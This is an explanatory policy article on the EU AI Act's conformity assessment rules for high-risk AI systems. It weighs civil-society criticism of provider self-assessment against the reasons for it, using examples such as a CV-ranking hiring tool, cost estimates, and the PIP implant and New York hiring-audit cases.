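# The self-assessment critique of the EU AI Act's conformity procedures for high-risk AI

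## Who checks a high-risk AI system before it goes on the EU market?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, leaves most others largely alone, and sets requirements for a class of "high-risk" systems. Companies may sell a high-risk system only after a conformity assessment, the process of showing that the system meets those requirements. For most of these systems, the company behind the system does the assessment itself, and nobody outside the company has to review the result before the sale. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, objected in 2021, with support from Access Now and other civil-society organisations, that this arrangement leaves wide room for self-regulation.

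No company has yet had to go through the procedure. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

Suppose a firm sells recruiters a tool that compares CVs with a job description and produces a ranked shortlist. The Act calls the firm the provider because it develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. An employer that uses the tool is a deployer. The provider is responsible for assessing conformity.

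### Two routes to high-risk status

The first route to high-risk status covers AI systems subject to the EU product laws listed in Annex I, which cover products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under *Article 6*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the AI system must be one of these products or a safety component of one, and the product law must require a third-party assessment, which involves an outside assessor.

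Under the second condition, AI in a product is not high-risk on this route if product law does not require an outside assessor, even where it serves a safety function. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of custom-made medical devices. Some belong to risk classes that normally need an outside assessor, but medical-device law exempts most custom-made devices, so these also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class. The 2026 amendment narrowed the route a little further by adding paragraphs to Article 6 that exclude AI used only for convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

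The second route, which the amendment did not change, is through Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes recruitment. The European Commission's *Employment*, a web page of draft examples, describes a tool very close to the CV-ranking tool: software that scores candidates against a job description and produces a "top 5". Recruiters may override the ranking, but the Commission still counts the tool as high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to the decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state the general rule that classification depends on the intended purpose, which a human in the loop does not change.

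Once a system is high-risk, the provider has to meet these requirements:

- Article 9: a risk management system that covers the whole life of the AI system.
- Article 10: data governance, including checks for bias in the training, validation and testing data. A tool that learned from a company's past hiring decisions could easily fail here.
- Article 11: technical documentation, complete before the sale.
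- Article 12: automatic logging of events.
- Article 13: enough transparency, and good enough instructions, for the deployer to interpret the output.
- Article 14: a design that lets people oversee the system.
- Article 15: an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- Article 17: a quality management system, meaning written procedures in the provider's organisation for design, testing, data handling and monitoring after the sale.

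Several of these requirements leave a lot to judgement. Article 15 sets no maximum error rate for a CV-ranking tool, and no limit on how much higher that rate can be for women than for men. Whoever does the conformity assessment has to decide, at least initially, what level of accuracy is "appropriate".

### Who does the assessment

Article 43 of the AI Act sets out who checks a high-risk system. When there is an outside assessor, it is a notified body, meaning an independent organisation, often a private certification company, that a member state has designated to do these assessments.

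| System | Ground for high-risk status | Who assesses it before the sale |
|---|---|---|
| CV-ranking tool | Annex III, point 4 | The provider |
| Face-recognition system that identifies people at a distance | Annex III, point 1 | The provider, if it has fully applied the relevant standards and prefers this route; otherwise a notified body |
| The same system, for police, migration or asylum authorities | Annex III, point 1 | As above, but a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body |
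| Diagnostic AI that needs third-party assessment as a medical device | Annex I | A notified body, under medical-device law |

The CV-ranking tool falls under the broadest rule, which covers every area in Annex III except biometrics (points 2 to 8). *Article 43* of the AI Act requires providers of these systems to use "internal control", the self-assessment procedure in Annex VI. The firm could pay an auditor for a second opinion, but that opinion would have no standing under Article 43. The same rule covers software that helps police assess the risk of reoffending or helps officials examine asylum claims. The European Commission can move any of these systems to third-party assessment through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity to do the assessments.

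Point 1, biometrics, covers remote identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. The provider may choose between internal control and a notified body only if it has applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications, both of which are technical rules with a special legal status. If these do not exist, or if the provider has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body. If a standard was published with a restriction, the provider must also use a notified body for the restricted part.

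A provider in this position can normally choose any notified body. If the system is for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a market surveillance authority does the notified body's work instead. This is a public body that otherwise checks products already on sale. The safeguard is narrow because it only replaces one outside assessor with another. A provider that has fully applied the standards can still choose internal control for a face-recognition system it sells to the police.

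The amendment also made the AI Office, part of the Commission, responsible for the third-party assessment of biometric systems that need one and are under the office's direct supervision. A system can come under that supervision when one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The Commission has a notified body carry out the assessment on its behalf.

Annex I products follow the procedure in their own sector's law, with the AI Act's requirements added to it. For example, when a notified body assesses an AI diagnostic device under medical device law, it checks the AI requirements in the same assessment. If a system is both an Annex I product and an Annex III use, the sector's procedure applies.

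This is the only part of Article 43 that the amendment rewrote. Before the amendment, Jacobs and colleagues at Germany's accreditation body found that several sector procedures did not require an audit of the quality management system. The new text requires an assessment of that system and applies the AI Act's own rules on approving and monitoring it. For some products this means noticeably more outside scrutiny, though the European Parliament and Council present it as a technical correction. However, Parliament and the Council also made clear that AI in a product does not by itself force the manufacturer to use a notified body. Where a sector law lets manufacturers avoid one by following harmonised standards, they can still do so if standards or common specifications also cover all the AI requirements.

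The amendment moved machinery out of this branch and into a part of Annex I where the sector's own law governs. The Commission must now write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules. Medical devices stayed where they were, but a separate proposal to reform medical-device law, which includes the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025), would also amend the Annex I list.

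### What internal control involves

Annex VI is short. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, a page of an unofficial site that reproduces the Act, the assessment consists of the first three steps below. The other three come from Articles 47 to 49. For the CV-ranking firm the sequence is:

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements.
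3. It verifies that the design and development process, and its plan for monitoring the tool after the sale, are consistent with that documentation.
4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, on its sole responsibility.
5. It affixes the CE marking, the sign by which a provider indicates that a product conforms to EU law.
6. It registers itself and the tool in an EU database.

Annex VI allows the people who built the tool to check it themselves. It prescribes no particular test, and the firm does not send its assessment to anyone. The CE marking does not show buyers that an outsider has approved the tool. A notified body's identification number follows the marking only if that body took part in the assessment, so the CV-ranking tool would have no number.

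Under *Annex VII* of the AI Act, a face-recognition provider that goes to a notified body submits its technical documentation and the records of its quality management system, and declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. The notified body reads the file and can demand more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must run adequate tests itself. It gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where that is relevant and necessary. It can also examine the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after other reasonable means of verification have failed.

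After its assessment, the notified body either issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. If it refuses because of the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After approval, the provider must still report planned changes that could affect compliance, give the notified body access to its premises, and undergo periodic audits of its quality management system.

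Both procedures assess a system against the same requirements, but only one has a notified body review the documentation before the system reaches the market. With the CV-ranking tool, the provider may be the only one to read the documentation for years. The provider must keep it for ten years and produce it if a market surveillance authority asks. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request it through that authority. The employer who buys the tool receives instructions for use. A rejected applicant can find the tool's declaration of conformity in the public database, but not the evidence behind it.

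A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes that a self-learning system makes within limits the provider set and documented in advance do not count. If the CV-ranking firm retrains its model every quarter, whether it must repeat the assessment depends largely on how it described the retraining at the start. Under internal control, the firm also first decides whether a change counts as a substantial modification.

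### What harmonised standards do

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can rebut this presumption of conformity with evidence. Common specifications, which the Commission can adopt itself when suitable standards are missing, have the same effect.

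Following the standards is voluntary, and the CV-ranking firm assesses its own system either way. Standards can turn a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" into methods and criteria the firm can work through, and following them puts it in a stronger position if an authority later disagrees with its assessment. A firm that ignores them has to justify its own solution from scratch.

The standards matter more for face recognition, because they determine whether the provider needs an outside assessor. They were behind schedule when Parliament and the Council amended the Act. Until the standards or common specifications are available, every provider of a high-risk biometric system has to use the Annex VII procedure, which requires an outside assessor.

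### Deciding that a system is not high-risk

A provider may not have to follow the conformity assessment procedures in Article 43 at all. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the provider itself judges whether its system qualifies. The system must do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of something a person has already done, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. An Annex III system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, is always high-risk.

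The CV-ranking tool should fail this test because it materially influences who gets an interview, and scoring applicants on their skills and likely performance looks very much like profiling. In the European Commission's draft examples, software that recognises the information in CVs and organises it in a database for recruiters to search is exempt, but it would probably lose the exemption if it also scored candidates' suitability. In its draft guidelines, the Commission also tries to close an obvious loophole by counting a tool that a provider has split into modules as a single system if the modules together influence the decision.

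A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before the sale, register the system under Article 49(2), and show the documentation to national authorities on request. No authority has to approve the claim first. The amendment did not change Article 49, but it reduced the information the provider enters in the database. The entry still names the condition the provider relies on, but no longer includes a short summary of the grounds or the member states where the system is on sale. The European Parliament and Council justified the cut as a way to reduce compliance costs, and kept the duty to document the full assessment. An outsider who doubts that a hiring tool deserves its exemption can therefore see which condition the provider relies on, but has to persuade an authority to request the reasoning behind it.

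## What did EDRi, Access Now and their allies argue, and what did they ask for?

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and then invited comments. The "self-regulation" charge comes from EDRi's *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021), submitted on 3 August. The 39-page submission discusses self-assessment in a few paragraphs about how the proposal divided duties between providers and deployers (called "users" in the 2021 texts). It gives far more space to practices EDRi wanted the EU to ban, such as face recognition in public places and predictive policing.

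EDRi wrote that the proposal allows "a very wide scope for self-regulation" by companies that develop high-risk AI. It was objecting to the rule in Article 43 that makes internal control the procedure for most Annex III systems.

### The argument

EDRi's first argument was that a company that judges its own system has a financial interest in passing it. BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, also saw a conflict of interest in its position paper *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021), because the company doing the assessment is also trying to get its product onto the market as quickly as possible. Even an honest firm with a launch date may lean towards calling the CV-ranking tool's accuracy "appropriate" when the tool makes more errors for women than for men.

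EDRi also claimed that providers lack the expertise to judge how their systems affect people's rights. This is in tension with its complaint that the requirements on providers are "highly technical in nature", since a provider's own engineers are probably the right people to check technical requirements. But the engineers may not know whether a gap in shortlisting rates amounts to unlawful discrimination. The two complaints are compatible if the underlying objection is that the Act makes providers check too little, though an outside assessor working from the same requirements would not fix that.

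EDRi and Access Now also objected that the proposal left two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to fill in much of the detail of the requirements. Both relied on the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, and Access Now's *Submission to the European Commission's adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) sets out their reasoning in more detail. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the two scholars called the standards bodies "arguably the most important actors" in the draft. The presumption of conformity gives providers good reason to work from the standard rather than the law's own wording. Civil-society organisations have little experience or influence in standards committees, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over the resulting standards. Access Now concluded that providers could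 use this process to lobby for weaker obligations than the Act itself imposes.

EDRi added that effects on fundamental rights are difficult to standardise at all. Bias is the clearest example, and BEUC could not see how a technical standard would help a provider determine which biases the law prohibits. If a standard set the tolerable difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates, the committee that wrote it would be taking a position on discrimination, which BEUC thinks is a job for legislators.

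ANEC (2021), which represents consumers in standardisation and belongs to the CEN-CENELEC committee on AI, argued that a standard only works if its provisions are clear, unambiguous and replicable. It expected this to be particularly hard to achieve for Annex III systems.

EDRi saw a loophole in the rules for biometric systems, because providers could avoid an outside assessor by following harmonised standards. It warned that "a key purported safeguard may in practice have no effect". That prediction depends on suitable standards existing, so the safeguard is strongest now and will weaken when the standards bodies finish their work.

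EDRi's last objection was that any assessment before sale comes too early to catch some of the most serious harms. A face-recognition system can meet every technical requirement and still enable mass surveillance when a shopping centre installs it. Some systems also keep learning after the assessment, which EDRi called a "snapshot-in-time". ANEC was sceptical of the exemption for changes planned in advance because it doubted that any learning system is closed enough for a provider to fully control the data it uses.

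EDRi saw another problem with building the law around providers. Deployers have to follow the provider's instructions for use, so a government agency that buys an AI system would take its operating rules from a private company. EDRi acknowledged that the drafters meant this duty to prevent misuse, but feared it would add to the power of large technology companies.

### What each group asked for

From this argument one might expect EDRi to have demanded a notified body for every high-risk system. It did not do so in this submission. Its main requests on assessment and accountability were:

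- Third-party assessment that biometric providers cannot avoid by following standards.
- Public access to conformity assessments, through the EU database of high-risk systems.
- A human rights impact assessment by the deployer before it uses a high-risk system. The deployer would have to consult affected groups and relevant authorities, publish the result and explain how it would reduce the harms. If it could not find adequate measures, it should not use the system.
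- Redress for people harmed by any AI system, high-risk or not, possibly including a way for them to trigger an investigation by the national authority.

The request to publish assessments bears most directly on internal control. The CV-ranking firm would still assess its own tool, but a rejected applicant, a trade union or a researcher could read the assessment and challenge it. This would be a much smaller change than bringing in notified bodies, and it might deter providers from making some of the judgements that suit them when no one else can see the assessment.

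In June, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, had already made a stronger demand than EDRi's by calling for outside assessment. EDRi cited their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) several times, including on biometrics and on which authorities should enforce the Act, but did not take up this recommendation.

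The two data protection bodies were not entirely consistent about how far third-party assessment should go. In their executive summary they wanted third parties to "always" assess high-risk systems before sale, but in the body of the opinion they wrote that this must "generally" happen, which leaves room for exceptions. They acknowledged that EU data protection law has no such requirement, even for high-risk processing. They wanted to go further because nobody yet fully understands the risks of AI, and they expected outside assessment to strengthen legal certainty and confidence. They also wanted a third party to audit compliance with data protection law before a system could carry the CE marking.

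Access Now wrote that it largely supported the joint opinion. It quoted the passage that makes compliance with EU law a precondition for the CE marking, but left out the next sentence, which is about the third-party audit. Its submission never mentions Article 43. Access Now said that the duties on providers could be stronger, without saying how, and then discussed what it saw as the larger gap, the lack of duties on deployers.

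Under the proposal, a deployer would have to assess the impact of a high-risk system only where data protection law already required an assessment. Access Now wanted a human rights impact assessment in all other cases. It also wanted the EU database to show where deployers use each system. Without that information, students could learn that an admissions tool was on the market but not whether their own university used it. On enforcement, Access Now asked for an individual complaints mechanism and for data protection authorities to supervise the Act.

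BEUC did ask for outside assessment as the rule. Its October 2021 paper accepted self-assessment only for systems that are not high-risk. For high-risk systems, it also wanted the market surveillance authority to receive the results and all relevant documentation before a system was sold, and the public to have access to them in a database. BEUC cited a survey in which independently checked products complied considerably better than self-declared ones. The survey came from the International Federation of Inspection Agencies, which has an obvious interest in that finding.

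Other organisations took similar positions. The German consumer federation vzbv wanted outside assessment to be mandatory under certain conditions, with lower fees for small and medium-sized providers. In 2025 the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, renewed the call for independent third-party audits of high-risk systems in its *Position Paper on European AI Regulation*. It warned that harmonised standards and internal assessments together risk shifting regulatory power to private actors. EDRi had made a similar diagnosis in 2021 but had not called for third-party audits of high-risk systems in general.

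On 30 November 2021, EDRi, Access Now, ANEC and seven other organisations published *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, a statement they had drafted together. The broadest coalition, 114 civil society organisations, signed it, but its nine goals do not include general third-party assessment either. The signatories argued that providers "cannot comprehensively assess the full potential impact" of a system during the conformity assessment, and concluded that deployers need their own duties.

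One of those duties would have required the deployer to verify that the system complied with the Act before using it, in addition to carrying out an impact assessment. For the CV-ranking tool, the employer would have provided a second check on the provider's work. An employer has less reason than the provider to want the tool to pass, but it would probably struggle to verify much from the instructions for use alone. It would need the technical documentation and someone able to evaluate it, and a small company that hires a few people a year is unlikely to have either.

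The signatories wanted CEN and CENELEC to set standards only on "genuinely technical aspects" and legislators to decide questions such as bias mitigation. They also wanted equality bodies, data protection authorities and civil society to participate effectively in writing the standards.

None of these groups explained why they did not ask for outside assessment in every case. Disagreement within the coalition may be part of the reason. In its own paper, ANEC had asked for assessment procedures proportionate to the risk, which would not necessarily mean a notified body for every Annex III system. For EDRi and Access Now, a likelier reason is that much of their argument concerns problems a notified body would not solve.

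### What a notified body would change

Of the critique's premises, outside assessment best addresses the conflict of interest. A notified body does not profit from sales of the CV-ranking tool, and it can refuse a certificate. However, the provider normally chooses the body and pays its fees, so outside assessment would reduce the conflict but not remove it. Mandatory third-party assessment would also close the biometric loophole, because no provider could opt out.

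Third-party assessment is less certain to add expertise. A certification company may know a lot about testing and documentation but no more than the provider about discrimination in hiring. It would help only if it employed people who understood both.

Outside assessment would do very little about problems with the standards, because notified bodies must also respect the presumption of conformity. If a standard sets a weak test for bias and the provider passes it, the notified body has limited grounds to object. The people who wrote the standard would still have made the important decision, and a certificate might even make it look more authoritative.

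A notified body would not see the context of use either, because it examines the system before the sale. It could not know which employers will buy the CV-ranking tool, whether recruiters will look beyond the top five names, or what the applicants in a particular town are like. In the same opinion in which they asked for outside assessment, the EDPB and EDPS acknowledged that a provider cannot always assess every use, and wrote that the deployer's later assessment should be more detailed. The follow-up duties in Annex VII would, however, give the notified body some view of changes after the sale.

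This makes the narrower requests look more coherent than they do at first. An impact assessment by the employer addresses the context of use, and limits on what standards may decide address the power of CEN and CENELEC. A complaints procedure could catch harms that every earlier check had missed. Outside biometrics, these measures leave the conflict of interest largely in place, even though it is the premise people most readily associate with the critique.

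### From self-assessment to self-classification

In 2023 the dispute spread to the earlier step of classifying systems as high-risk. The 2021 proposal treated the uses listed in Annex III as high-risk, so the CV-ranking firm would have had no say in its system's classification. During the final negotiations, the EU institutions considered letting providers judge that a listed system was not high-risk, an idea that became Article 6(3). BEUC objected in *AI Act* (2023), a letter to policymakers dated 2 October, before the third round of talks. Its first recommendation is that high-risk classification "should be automatic".

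EDRi's premise about financial interest applies more strongly to classification. A provider that assesses its system leniently under internal control still has to go through the whole procedure, so it saves only part of the cost of compliance. A provider that wrongly classifies its system as not high-risk avoids nearly all of the procedure and its cost, so it has a stronger reason to misclassify.

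Self-classification also limits what mandatory outside assessment could achieve, because a notified body only sees systems that providers have accepted are high-risk. If every such system needed an outside assessor, providers would have more reason to claim the exemption. Anyone who wants third-party assessment as the rule therefore also needs automatic classification, or at least an authority that checks exemptions.

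### Is "self-regulation" the right word?

Self-regulation usually means that an industry writes its own rules and polices itself. The AI Act mostly does not fit that definition, but how well it fits depends on whether one looks at who writes the rules, who first checks compliance or who punishes violations.

Parliament and the Council wrote the Act's requirements, which are binding, unlike the voluntary ethics guidelines that came before. Access Now, which had long criticised "self-regulatory approaches" to AI, welcomed the proposal as a workable framework that needed significant changes. So at least one of the main critics saw the Act as a departure from self-regulation.

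Private bodies, however, write the standards that supply the detail. BEUC quoted an Advocate General of the EU's Court of Justice who had described standardisation as "legislative delegation in favour of a private standardisation body". The fuller passage in BEUC's footnote is less damning, because it adds that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work, and that a standard has legal effect only after the Commission publishes its reference. The Commission can therefore refuse a bad standard, but it depends on the standards bodies to produce a good one on time. In the recitals of the 2026 amendment, the legislators cited delayed standards, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment frameworks, as a cause of extra compliance burdens. Where no standard settles a question, the provider has to answer it first. EDRi again called this "self-regulatory", because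 the proposal left providers to define what counts as accurate.

EDRi and BEUC both cited Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius for the view that the Act harmonises the rules so fully that it could prevent member states from setting stricter ones. If that reading is correct, a government that distrusted internal control could not require a notified body to assess hiring tools sold in its market.

EDRi's label best fits the first check, which most providers of Annex III systems carry out alone. "Self-assessment" is more exact, but EDRi's label does convey how much judgement the provider exercises in the process.

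The label fits worst on punishment. A market surveillance authority can order a provider to correct or withdraw a system and can impose fines, powers well beyond those of a trade association with a code of conduct. How much this counts against the label depends on how often authorities check providers' self-assessments. The 114 organisations pointed out that the Commission expected national supervisory authorities to need only 1 to 25 full-time staff per member state, and called this "clearly insufficient".

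## Why let providers assess themselves, and would outside assessors do better?

The European Commission considered requiring a notified body to assess every high-risk system but decided against it. It reserved outside assessment for products whose sector laws already required it and for remote biometric identification. For the other Annex III systems, it argued in the memorandum attached to its 2021 proposal that self-assessment "combined with a strong ex-post enforcement" could be an effective and reasonable solution.

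### The Commission's reasons

The Commission mainly argued that it was too early to require outside assessment. The EU was regulating AI for the first time, the technology was changing quickly, expertise in auditing it was only starting to accumulate, and notified bodies would need time to expand. Mandatory outside assessment might have led to long queues, or to certificates from people who did not know what to look for. A company that has spent decades certifying lifts has no established method for deciding whether a CV-ranking tool treats women fairly, and would probably have to learn one from the providers it was assessing.

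Parliament and the Council used much the same reasoning in the final Act, in a passage reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 125* page. They cited the current experience of product-safety certifiers and the different nature of the risks, and limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase", for which they set no end date. They also opened the recital by calling it important to develop an adequate third-party procedure for high-risk AI. So they defended internal control as a sensible way to start, a weaker claim than that providers are the best judges of their own systems.

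But certifiers gain experience by certifying. If the law doesn't require them to assess hiring tools, they have little reason to recruit people who understand discrimination in hiring, and their inexperience can remain a reason for internal control indefinitely. Notified bodies will get some practice with AI by assessing biometric systems and medical devices, but only part of it will apply to recruitment or credit scoring.

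The other half of the Commission's argument was that especially strong enforcement after the sale would make up for lighter checks before it. Once a hiring tool is in use, an authority can examine how it treats real applicants, which nobody can do before launch. But that comes too late for people the tool has already wrongly rejected. The Commission also expected authorities to need roughly the same number of staff whether or not the law required any checks before the sale, which is hard to reconcile with a plan for especially strong enforcement.

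The Commission could cite its 2020 consultation, in which more than half of the respondents who expressed a view on enforcement favoured combining self-assessment before sale with enforcement afterwards. Support was strongest among business associations, whose members would do the assessing, so the result is weak evidence about whether the system works.

### Does self-declaration work for other products?

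Industry defends self-assessment by pointing to the EU's record with other goods. CIPL (2021), a think tank funded by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth and 80 member companies, wrote that harmonised standards and self-assessment had "proven successful" in producing safe and trusted technology. It thought requiring prior approval for all high-risk AI would harm innovation, and noted that many companies already had self-assessment processes under data protection law that they could adapt.

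CIPL offered no data on the safety record, and the comparison is weaker than it looks because a manufacturer that self-declares an electrical appliance can usually follow a standard with a defined test and a pass mark. The CV-ranking firm has to use internal control even if no such standard exists. In 2021 the Commission assumed that a large set of AI standards would be ready within three to four years, but they were not ready by then.

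CIPL also wanted providers to calibrate the requirements using their own risk assessments. It asked for the duty to use error-free data to be softened to a duty to make best efforts or meet industry standards, which was reasonable, since no large dataset is free of errors. But a provider has a great deal of freedom if it both adjusts the requirements and judges whether it has met them.

Meeri Haataja, who runs the AI company Saidot, and Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, offer a more careful defence in *Reflections on the EU's AI Act* (2022). They considered self-assessment against standards proportionate, partly because a standards committee can draw on more kinds of expertise than one provider's AI team. They expected market surveillance data to reveal when systems that followed a standard still broke the rules. They also warned that companies can capture standards and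 use them to keep competitors out. Their defence is persuasive where a good standard exists, but it does not help much when a provider has to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means.

Critics could have cited an example from the Commission's own economic analysis, which acknowledged that recruitment software might be profitable if the provider ignored the requirements, but not if the provider had to stop it from discriminating against women. The Commission was willing to lose such products. Under internal control, however, the provider that would lose the product also decides whether it meets the requirements.

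### What an insider can do

The best argument for internal assessment is that an internal team can examine people, parts of the organisation and the technical system together, while the system is still being built. This argument has little to do with cost or capacity. All three can be the subject of an audit, and *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) describes the Act's procedures as a form of auditing, meaning a structured check of whether behaviour is consistent with principles, rules or norms.

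Suppose the CV-ranking model learns to mark down applicants with career gaps, which would hurt many women who took parental leave. An engineer who notices this in the second month can change the training data or the model before anyone has built much on top of it. A notified body that reads the file in the twelfth month sees the finished tool and the tests the provider chose to document. It can ask for more evidence, but it would first have to suspect a problem.

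Some of the same researchers later published capAI (2022), a procedure that shows what a serious internal assessment might look like. The provider conducts a confidential internal review covering the system's life from design to retirement. It also writes a summary for the EU database and can produce a scorecard for customers and other outsiders. A provider that did all this would learn much more about its system than Annex VI requires.

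But Annex VI doesn't require a provider to work that hard. Mökander and colleagues concluded that the proposal needed, above all, verifiable criteria in place of vague concepts and stronger institutional safeguards around internal checks. The two depend on each other. A separate compliance team could tell the engineers that the tool's error rate for women is too high, but without a criterion the engineers can disagree.

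Haataja and Bryson suggested tying the documentation to the system's code, revision history and data. They did not want developers to "Volkswagen" it, a reference to the carmaker that programmed its diesel cars to behave differently in emissions tests. Tying the documentation to the system in this way would make misleading documentation harder to produce and help an outside assessor as much as an internal one.

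### What would outside assessment cost?

The main cost estimates come from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the think tank CEPS did with ICF and Wavestone. The Commission used it to estimate that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop and that meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000. That added cost assumes that providers already do about a third of the work as normal business practice. It also leaves out the cost of making a system accurate and robust, which the Commission expected any competent company to bear anyway.

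The Commission estimated that a notified body's review of the documentation would add another €3,000 to €7,500, assuming the review takes one to two and a half days. That seems very little time to check the data, tests and design of a system that helps decide who gets a job. If reviews are that short, outside assessment is cheap but probably shallow.

The Commission estimated that outside assessment of every AI system in the EU would cost €1 billion to €3 billion in 2025. It expected 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk, so assessing only those would cost roughly €50 million to €450 million. That is less than 1% of the Commission's upper estimate of AI investment, €65 billion. On these figures, cost was not a strong reason to exempt most of Annex III from outside assessment.

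Actual prices look higher. *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists prices for Annex VII assessments by BSI, a large certification company that was still seeking designation for AI at the time. The standard rate for reviewing documentation, datasets and models is €4,356 a day, with a minimum of three days.

| Item | Commission's estimate, 2021 | BSI's price, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of one system's documentation | €3,000–7,500 | At least €13,068 |
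| Audit of the quality management system, per day | €1,000–2,000 | €2,390 |
| Application fee, up to ten sites | Not given | €6,535 |
| Annual management fee, lowest tier | Not given | €2,720 |

A small provider would therefore pay more than €22,000 in the first full year, not counting the audit of its quality management system. BSI gives micro-companies a 20% discount. The fees are a real expense for a start-up with one product, though a supplier that sells the same tool to hundreds of employers could absorb them easily.

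In 2021, the Center for Data Innovation published much larger figures, claiming that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025 and that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) called these figures grossly exaggerated. The Center had used an estimate of 17% extra cost, which applies only to companies that don't already meet any of the requirements, and appeared to have applied it to all AI investment. CEPS had assumed that only 10% of systems would bear the cost.

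The €400,000 figure has a firmer basis. CEPS estimated that a quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch and €71,400 a year to maintain. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out of the impact assessment, reasoning that most companies making AI systems already had one, so including it would be "misleading". Medical-device manufacturers may already have one, but a five-person software company seems less likely to.

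Providers need a quality management system under either procedure, though. This system is the most expensive item in the debate, but the Act itself requires it, so providers do not avoid the cost by using internal control instead of a notified body.

### The shortage of assessors

The limited capacity of outside assessors is a better argument for self-assessment than cost, and it still applies. The European Commission reported delays in designating conformity assessment bodies when it proposed the Digital Omnibus in 2025. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that the bodies that assess medical devices also complained of delays, because some member states were behind in appointing the authorities that designate such bodies.

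After the EU tightened its medical-device rules in 2017, there were too few notified bodies to process the applications in time, and in 2023 Parliament and the Council extended the transition for many older devices to 2027 or 2028. If every Annex III system had needed a certificate from the start, useful products might have waited behind dangerous ones in a similar queue.

A shortage of assessors is a reason to phase in outside assessment, starting with the riskiest uses, but it does not justify keeping hiring tools under internal control once there are enough assessors.

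### How well have outside assessors done?

The comparison that most favours certification is the inspection industry's own survey, which BEUC cited. The industry has an interest in the result. Careful manufacturers may also be more willing to pay for certification, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the independent check itself. The result may not transfer to AI either, because testing whether a kettle gives electric shocks is much easier than testing whether a ranking is fair.

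The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how badly outside assessment can fail. PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel and sold them to several hundred thousand women. Its notified body, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. TÜV Rheinland never inspected the business records, which might have shown what silicone PIP was buying, and never had the implants tested. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

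In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty under the old medical-device rules to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act once it had evidence that a device might not comply. Lawmakers have since made unannounced audits compulsory for medical devices.

An AI provider could deceive an assessor in much the same way, by submitting one model and selling another, or by choosing test data on which its tool does well. Annex VII lets a notified body run tests and obtain data, and it requires periodic audits but not surprise ones. Still, PIP is a single scandal, so it can't show how often outside assessment fails. Internal control would hardly have stopped a company committing fraud. The case supports tougher outside assessment more than it supports having none, and it suggests that buyers may trust a certificate more than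 they should.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is closer to the CV-ranking example. It bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no limit on the gap between groups, so employers can keep using a tool that does badly in the audit.

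In 2024, researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society reported that 155 student investigators had checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and each employer initially decides whether its tool does.

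In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for the law had received two complaints in two years. The department had looked at 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

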